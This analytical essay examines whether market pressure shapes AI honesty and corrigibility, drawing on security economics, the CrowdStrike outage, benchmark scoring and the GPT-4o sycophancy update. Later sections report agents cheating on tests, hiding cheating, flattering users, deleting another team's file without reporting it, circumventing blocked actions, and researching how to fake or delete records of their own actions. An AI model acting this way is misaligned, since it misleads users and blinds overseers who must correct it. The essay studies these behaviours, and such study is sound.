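Investors seem to expect security flaws to cost vendors money. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) compared vendors' share prices after a flaw was announced with the prices that general market movements would predict. Vendors lost about 0.6 per cent of their value on average. The loss was larger for severe flaws, for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when the vendor had no patch ready.

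For a company worth $10 billion, 0.6 per cent is $60 million, which could pay for a lot of testing. But even ten such losses would be small compared with the value of dominating a market, so the finding is compatible with Anderson's argument about being first. The finding also covers only flaws that became public. A vendor could avoid the loss by preventing flaws or by keeping quiet about them, and the larger loss when there is no patch mainly encourages vendors to prepare one before the announcement.

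### How much security a firm should buy

A firm can have a low security budget without being careless. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb calculated that, under a wide range of conditions, a firm protecting a set of information should spend no more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would otherwise expect.

The reason is that security spending has diminishing returns. Let E be the yearly loss that a firm expects if it spends nothing, and suppose that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. If the firm spends z, its expected loss falls to Ee⁻ᵃᶻ, where a measures how well the protection works. The firm wants to minimise its total cost:

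z + Ee⁻ᵃᶻ

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, which happens when spending z = ln(aE)/a. As a share of the original expected loss E, this is ln(aE)/(aE). The share is largest when aE equals e, about 2.72, where it reaches 1/e, or 36.8 per cent.

The table shows the best choice for a firm with an unprotected expected loss of $1 million a year.

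| Share of remaining risk removed by each $100,000 | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% or less | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 14% | $270,000 | $667,000 |
| 24% | $368,000 | $368,000 |
| 63% | $230,000 | $100,000 |

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm spends nothing on security when protection barely works and relatively little when it works very well. They found that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, which may be too expensive to protect. A rational firm might likewise spend almost nothing on an AI agent's rarest failures, because nobody can yet offer much protection against them.

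The calculation counts only the firm's own losses. If customers bear half of the loss in the 24 per cent row, the firm's best spending falls by more than two-thirds, from $368,000 to $113,000. The total expected loss, including the customers' half, doubles to about $736,000.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm knows its risks, cares only about the expected loss, and can adjust its spending in small steps. They proved the 37 per cent limit for two families of curves that describe how spending reduces risk. Mathematicians later extended the limit to other families, but if one of the model's conditions is relaxed, it can be worth spending as much as the whole expected loss.

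The 37 per cent rule assumes that a firm can buy safety in small steps, which it cannot do when choosing between agents A and B. A's expected loss is $200,000 a year, and switching to B removes $180,000 of it at a cost of $100,000 in savings. That cost is 50 per cent of the expected loss, well above the limit, but still worth paying because only two agents are on offer. If the firm could buy the same kind of caution in any quantity, it would spend only about $66,000, or 33 per cent of the expected loss. The rule is therefore a poor guide to choosing between two agents, though it is a useful reminder that more safety is not always worth the money.

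### CrowdStrike after its outage

If the reputation argument is right, customers will leave a vendor that fails them badly. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for intruders. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. An *Earnings call transcript* for the quarter to January 2025 gives the company's gross retention as 97 per cent. This is the share of existing subscription revenue that a company keeps, excluding any extra purchases by customers. Market Inference's *CrowdStrike's Fiscal 2026 ARR Hits $5.3B* (2026), a summary of the annual report, puts net retention, which includes those purchases, at 115 per cent in January 2026. In its *Current Report* (2026), CrowdStrike says that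 both rates rose in the quarter to July 2026.

CrowdStrike's growth did slow, with the company reporting that its yearly subscription revenue rose 20 per cent in the year after the outage, compared with 32 per cent in the year before. The outage may have put off new customers, who could choose a rival without having to replace anything. But growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so the outage probably does not explain the whole difference. Growth then recovered to 24 per cent in the year to January 2026 and 25 per cent in the year to July. By November the company was strong enough to agree to buy another security firm, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion in shares, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reported.

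Customers may have stayed partly because replacing security software on thousands of computers is expensive and risky. CrowdStrike also offered affected customers packages that included temporary discounts, according to Stock Market Nerd's *CrowdStrike (CRWD)*. Some customers may have decided that the company would be unusually careful after such a public failure, or that Falcon was still the best at stopping intruders. The outage was a reliability failure and gave them little reason to think Falcon had become worse at detecting attacks. By 2026 the company's chief executive was also crediting AI with increasing demand for security, so the recent growth is weak evidence of how customers judged the outage.

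If customers stayed because they sensibly expected better behaviour, the reputation mechanism may be working, but if they stayed because leaving was too expensive, a vendor can survive a disaster without improving. Retention figures can't distinguish these explanations. It would be more informative to compare customers whose contracts expired soon after the outage with those locked in for several more years.

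CrowdStrike's legal costs from the outage have been modest so far. In the quarter to April 2026, it recorded $18.1 million in outage-related expenses after insurance, about 1.3 per cent of its quarterly revenue. It described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurers cover them entirely. A court dismissed two consolidated lawsuits against its officers and directors in March 2026. Delta Air Lines is still suing the company, and a judge allowed part of its case to continue, so the costs could grow.

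Many of the people affected were never CrowdStrike's customers. Airline passengers could not punish the company by cancelling a subscription, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* describes proposed class actions over disrupted flights. A developer whose agent fails at a bank or hospital could similarly harm many people who had no say in choosing the agent.

### Technical debt

Some damage from poor software builds up too slowly to show as a particular failure. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in code create later, for example when programmers skip tests or copy a section instead of reorganising it. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. A shortcut lets a team finish a feature sooner, but the time it adds to later work is like interest on a loan.

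Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019), in *Software developer productivity loss due to technical debt*, asked 43 developers to report regularly on their work for several weeks. On average, the developers said they wasted 23 per cent of their time because of technical debt. This figure is approximate, since developers may misjudge how long the same work would have taken with better code.

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) analysed 39 commercial codebases and found 15 times as many defects in low-quality code as in high-quality code. Resolving an issue in the low-quality code took 124 per cent longer on average. The true effects may be smaller, because Tornhill's company sells the tool that graded the code, and difficult features might lead to both messy code and more defects. Even much smaller effects would be expensive for a firm with hundreds of programmers.

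A quarterly budget leaves out most of the cost of a coding shortcut. Suppose a shortcut saves $100,000 now and adds $15,000 to the cost of later work in each following quarter. The firm is $100,000 ahead after the first quarter and $55,000 ahead after the first year. By the end of the second year it has lost $5,000, and the loss grows until someone repairs the code. The accounts show programmers' salaries but don't separate out the time wasted on old shortcuts, and the manager who approved the shortcut may have changed jobs.

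Taking on technical debt can still be sensible. A start-up that would fail without an early release is right to take shortcuts, and it has no reason to tidy code that it will throw away next month. But the firm that takes a shortcut usually has to deal with the resulting problems itself, so externalities explain little of why firms take on too much technical debt. They do so mainly because they misjudge their own interest or reward managers for short-term results.

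Coding agents make it easier to take on technical debt. A firm that counts completed features will record the time an agent saves, but any debt in the agent's code will slow down programmers or other agents later. Agents could also make repairs much cheaper, and then the same debt would matter less.

### The PHP flaws and cheaper inspection

Software flaws stayed hidden largely because finding them took so much skilled work, but AI is changing that. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

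News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

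PHP's code is free and public, so anyone could have inspected it before, but somebody had to do that work for its quality to be known. AI makes the work easier for both defenders and attackers, and an example in Anderson's 2001 paper helps show who benefits.

Anderson imagined a large program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one flaw, while a defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, with only about a 1 per cent chance that these include the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, which would require 100 million hours.) The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the program can remain open to attack even if the defender does far more testing.

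Now suppose that AI multiplies the amount of testing on both sides. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, a year of testing gives these results:

| Testing by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender also finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 1% | About 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 63% | 37 |
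| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Cheaper inspection helps the attacker at first, and helps the defender only once testing is thorough enough to find nearly every flaw. The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, that programmers add no new ones, and that everyone installs fixes immediately. The last assumption is especially optimistic, as WannaCry showed.

Cheap inspection could also help buyers compare products. Anderson and Moore thought the cost of finding a new vulnerability was a reasonable measure of how secure a program is. When they wrote, two firms were buying vulnerabilities from researchers, but neither published its prices. Today a large buyer could run the same AI audit on two rival programs, with the same budget for each, and count the serious flaws found in each. Vendors of closed software could refuse such an audit, but they would lose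 some trust if their rivals accepted.

The same method should work on the ordinary software around an agent, including the code that controls its permissions and its stop button. It works less directly on the model. An auditor cannot trace a tendency to misreport failures to a faulty line of code, so testers have to put the model in many situations and observe what it does. AI can make those tests much cheaper to write and grade. However, a developer that finds a problem may have to retrain the model, which could change its behaviour in other ways and require more tests.

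### What the market came to reward

Software buyers rewarded features, early release and quick repairs. They also came to spend heavily on separate security products, and CrowdStrike alone now has more than $6 billion a year in subscriptions. Firms clearly care about security, but this money goes to companies that protect flawed software and gives the vendors of that software little reason to write it better. Firms spend in much the same way when they restrict and monitor their AI agents but do not pay more for an honest model.

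The market did much less to reward software that had few hidden flaws or that protected people other than the buyer. The economist Hal Varian pointed out in 2000 that someone might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. Better information would not change that choice, because the buyer already understands it.

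The losses customers bore themselves seem to have depended most on whether they could compare vendors. When several vendors' products shared a flaw, customers could see who fixed it first, so vendors competed to fix such flaws quickly. But customers had no way to count the flaws that remained, and vendors' share prices fell only when somebody announced one. Switching costs also limited what unhappy customers could do.

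If testers publish comparable rates of false reports for rival agents, buyers could compare agents on those rates, much as they could compare software vendors on slow patches. They could also compare how reliably agents obey a stop command, at least in situations that testers can stage. Rare disasters are more like undiscovered software flaws, which buyers can't see in advance. Where outsiders bear most of the loss from such disasters, the history of software gives little reason to expect buyers to pay to prevent them.

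## Whether market pressure makes models less honest or harder to correct

A software vendor determines how secure its program is mainly by how much work it puts into the code, whereas an AI developer shapes a model's honesty and corrigibility largely through training. Customer pressure can therefore make models less honest or harder to correct only if it changes what developers train for in a way that works against safety. Whether the change works against safety depends on γ, which in the two-task model is positive when performance and safety conflict and negative when improving one improves the other.

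### How customers' preferences reach training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update went wrong, describes in detail how the company trains and releases its models. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers on such things as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

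Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it on sets of test questions as a proxy for how useful it will be. Experienced staff try it out, and OpenAI also tests it for safety. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how they use it.

Individual users influence a model quite directly, because their ratings can serve as a reward signal in training and count again in A/B tests. Firms that buy agents influence it less directly, through their choice of model. The teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* picked whichever capable model did best on their own task, so a developer that wants their business presumably trains for benchmarks that resemble such tasks.

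In 2025, OpenAI tested its models for deception and for hallucination, which means stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. But it used the results more to track overall progress than to decide whether to release a model, and the safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Better measurement may therefore not be enough, since a developer can measure honesty and still give it little weight.

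### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, its expected score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a test gives no points for admitting ignorance and doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model gets the best expected score by always guessing if its guess might be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

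They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score from answering becomes p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means losing one point per mistake, and a threshold of 0.75 means losing three. (The paper gives two for the second case, but its formula gives three.)

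Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 300, while the other guesses and gets 60 of them right.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 760 |
| 1 | 700 | 520 |
| 3 | 700 | 40 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a program repair passes automatic checks. A coding agent that reports it could not fix the fault gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair and calls it finished.

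Honesty and measured performance conflict here because of the scoring rule. A model that is both capable and honest isn't necessarily harder to build, and under a different rule it would score higher than a less honest one. This makes the conflict unusually easy to remove. It could still last a long time, because a developer that trained its model to admit ignorance before the popular benchmarks changed would drop in the rankings.

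The pressure in this case comes from the people who design benchmarks and the developers who compete on them. Firms seeking returns add to it when they choose from the top of a ranking, while individual users contribute little. Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives, but they did not test it by training models under the two scoring rules and comparing how honest the models became.

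Models would state some falsehoods even without this pressure. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make errors even if its initial training text contains none, particularly about facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to invent answers about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Several methods used later in training reduce such errors, so benchmarks with poor scoring rules probably slow an improvement in honesty that developers are otherwise making.

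### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

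Training could favour flattery even if nobody set out to reward it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.69. If they count for 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards it.

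OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The new model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their concern. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

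This is good evidence that when a leading developer measures user approval, its model can lose a quality the developer cares about but doesn't measure. However, the pressure came from individual ChatGPT users, not from firms seeking returns. A firm gains nothing from an invoice agent that flatters its staff, but it might still reward a related fault if the manager who decides whether to renew the contract likes cheerful progress reports.

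Defenders of the market can also cite this episode as evidence. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good. But flattery on this scale was easy to notice. If the same reward signal had made the model only slightly more agreeable with each update, it is much less clear that anyone would have reversed the changes.

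### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Developers also learn what people like by asking raters to compare answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues to support the claim that raters prefer answers that agree with them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones, and a reward model, a program trained to predict their ratings, learns the same preference. A language model trained to get high scores from the reward model can then do better by inventing a plausible answer than by answering "I don't know."

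These are individuals' preferences, and they would affect training even if nobody were selling anything. Raters may also look at the answers for only a minute or two. Someone who picks the flattering answer might still cancel a subscription to a flattering assistant after acting on its bad advice. A more informative test would let people use a candid model and a flattering one for several months each and then see which they kept. Firms are better placed than most individuals to learn from experience, because they can compare what an agent told them with what happened to the invoice or the program.

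### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) describe an experiment that comes closer to the situation of a firm seeking returns. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred.

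One training method used only the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The table gives their results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

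| Harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.02% | 24.97% |
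| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a product description did not mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model advertised it as soft, flexible silicone. The gains in persuasion also seem real, at least for sales. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result.

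The effects were mostly small. El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The share of pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, which is the 14.0 per cent rise. That is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand, which would still add up to many for a large retailer.

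Competition is also unlikely to explain the whole increase. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more persuasive, so some of the change may come simply from retraining a small model. Training a copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two effects. Winning often conflicted with honesty in this experiment, but not always. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

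A shop that trained its sales agent on completed purchases would create much the same incentive, so here the pressure does come from a firm that wants a return. But the agent would be deceiving the shop's customers, so this is mainly an externality. It is weak evidence about whether firms will end up with agents that lie to the firms themselves. Commercial developers also combine many reward signals, whereas these models had only an instruction to protect their honesty.

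### When a firm accepts whatever passes its tests

A firm can also influence an agent after training, through the rule it uses to accept work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

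Agents then copied their teammates' cheating. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted also cheated 70 per cent of the time on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen only an empty record.

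Firms often accept code because it passes its tests, as Dhanorkar and colleagues found among experienced developers. Vaid's findings suggest that a deployer that rewards measurable results like this will get more cheating from the same model, whatever its developer trained it for. They also suggest that catching cheats late does little good if other agents can already see them. Deployers could therefore fix part of the problem by controlling what agents see of one another's work.

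Cheating and dishonesty often go together. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

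Learning to cheat may also make models misbehave in other ways. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If learning to cheat has this effect, a developer that pushes hard for performance on tests with loopholes could lose some safety properties unrelated to those tests. Developers have a strong reason to close the loopholes, because a model that cheats in training also learns less about how to do the work.

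### How much agents from different developers cheat

Not all leading commercial models cheat a lot, which suggests that commercial pressure does not inevitably make agents dishonest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

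| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The margin of error puts Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so it might cheat about as rarely as Sol or as often as Neon. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

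Astra, Fable 5.2 and Neon are among the most capable models on sale, and all three cheat much less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can apparently be inexpensive without cheating often. Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, cheats about as rarely as Astra, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line Google sells on speed and low cost, cheats the most. A firm that wants an inexpensive agent can therefore avoid most of the cheating by choosing carefully, if it has seen figures like these.

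A comparison between developers cannot show that safety and performance help each other (a negative γ), because developers differ in how much money they have and how much they care about safety. Suppose that for two developers the tasks compete, with γ at 0.5. The first has a reward for performance of 0.8 and other reasons for safety worth 0.5. The second is richer and more concerned about safety, with values of 1.2 and 1.0. By the two-task formula, the first puts 0.73 into performance and 0.13 into safety, and the second puts in 0.93 and 0.53, which is more of both even though the tasks compete.

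Commercial pressure is making the second developer's models less safe, although they are still safer than its rival's. If its reward for performance fell from 1.2 to 0.8, its safety effort would rise from 0.53 to 0.80. On a chart of the two developers, safety and performance would appear to rise together, because the second developer does better on both.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models, which range from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, are all far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating can therefore fall quickly while a developer competes hard for customers, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the crowding-out argument. But a developer may have decided to spend more on preventing cheating between one model and the next,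 perhaps after the incidents of summer 2026, and in that case the fall would not show whether the two tasks compete.

To determine the sign of γ, a developer would have to train several copies of one model, give measured performance a different weight in each, keep everything else the same, and test all of them for honesty. El and Zou's experiment is a small version of this, with two levels of pressure and weak models. Developers could run it on their best models. They probably have similar results already, since OpenAI says it tests many training adjustments separately before combining them.

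The tracker also shows why the answer may differ between kinds of safety. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in tests of prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for cheating. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gray Swan also lists sycophancy at 17.0 per cent and dark patterns, or manipulative tactics, at 30.7 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the cheating rates could choose an agent that is honest about its work but easy for an outsider to hijack.

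Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they do not end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. The figures are too new to have affected what firms buy. If defenders of the market are right, developers near the bottom should now lose business customers or improve quickly. The next few rounds of results will be a fair test of that prediction.

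### Evidence on corrigibility

There is less evidence about whether commercial pressure makes agents harder to correct. The most detailed case from 2026 is the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer for the agents' hacking test worked.

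The agents also extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. Tampering with these records would make agents harder to correct, because people need to know what an agent has done to correct it. Some agents even risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, so maximising their own scores doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

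Agents have also worked around restrictions in less dramatic settings. MIRI reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get the same result with other commands. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents based on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

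The pressure in the Hugging Face attack came from a score, with no customer involved, and it led agents to interfere with the means of overseeing them. Buyers could have a similar effect if developers trained agents on whether customers accepted their work, but that is still a guess. These cases also concern agents that broke limits set in advance, and such an agent might still stop immediately when told to.

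Ordinary use probably pushes developers to make agents respond to routine corrections, but it gives them much less reason to make agents accept shutdown late in a long task, because customers rarely test that. A developer could test whether pressure for speed makes agents resist shutdown by training two copies of an agent, penalizing one for every minute it spends waiting for approval, and then ordering both to stop halfway through their work. If the penalized copy kept working more often, a firm that buys agents based on hours saved would be paying for speed at the expense of corrigibility.

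### Developers racing one another

Developers might neglect safety even if every buyer judged agents perfectly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives. Being first is worth a great deal, but a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

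The main result is that dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm shifts towards speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to them of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out will still suffer if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

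In a much simpler model of the race, each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent on speed, and the winner's chance of causing a disaster equals the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. A winner that avoids disaster gets 100 points, and a disaster costs every firm 100 points. If each of n firms chooses the fraction that is best for it given what the others do, each spends (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its resources on speed.

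| Number of firms | Resources spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 points |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 points |
| 10 | 31% | −24 points |

When five firms race, each expects to lose 14 points and would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that leaves the race while the other four continue as before expects to lose 29 points, so it stays.

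The race between AI developers explains some of the facts better than pressure from buyers does. No customer had asked for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said in 2026 that it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI on its own. Because buyers aren't part of this race, better measurement of agents' ROI would not slow it down.

Other facts fit it less well. OpenAI attributes the release of the flattering GPT-4o update to good user ratings, and its account does not mention rivals. In Gray Swan's tracker, cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly 80 between models whose developers are all in the same race and sell to many of the same kinds of buyer. Neither form of pressure can explain that difference without something that varies between developers, such as their training methods or how much their leaders care.

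The model also assumes that speed and safety need the same scarce resources, which is close to assuming that γ is positive. If work that made an AI model more honest also made it more capable, racing would do less harm. The theoretical model is about a catastrophe caused by AGI, so it applies to false reports about invoices only if hurried developers also skimp on ordinary reliability.

The two kinds of pressure are connected, because part of the reward for being first is the money that firms will later pay for agents. If buyers insisted on evidence of safety, a developer that finished early with an unsafe system would gain less, and so would have less reason to hurry.

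The two explanations imply different policies, however. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of competitors can make the race safer in some circumstances. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. But with fewer developers, buyers are less able to punish dishonest agents by switching suppliers, so a government that merged developers to slow the race would weaken the threat of lost customers on which the reputation argument depends.

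In the model, a cautious public project to build AGI could also help by leading private firms to take more care. A firm's commitment to go slowly could help too, because its rivals would feel less need to hurry, but only if they found the commitment convincing. A company can rewrite a voluntary pledge whenever keeping it becomes expensive, so Anthropic's decision to stop promising a delay may not conflict with the model. A law that bound every developer would be more convincing. Bueno de Mesquita thinks some AI companies may call for regulation while spending billions on going faster because common rules would let each of them slow down without falling behind.
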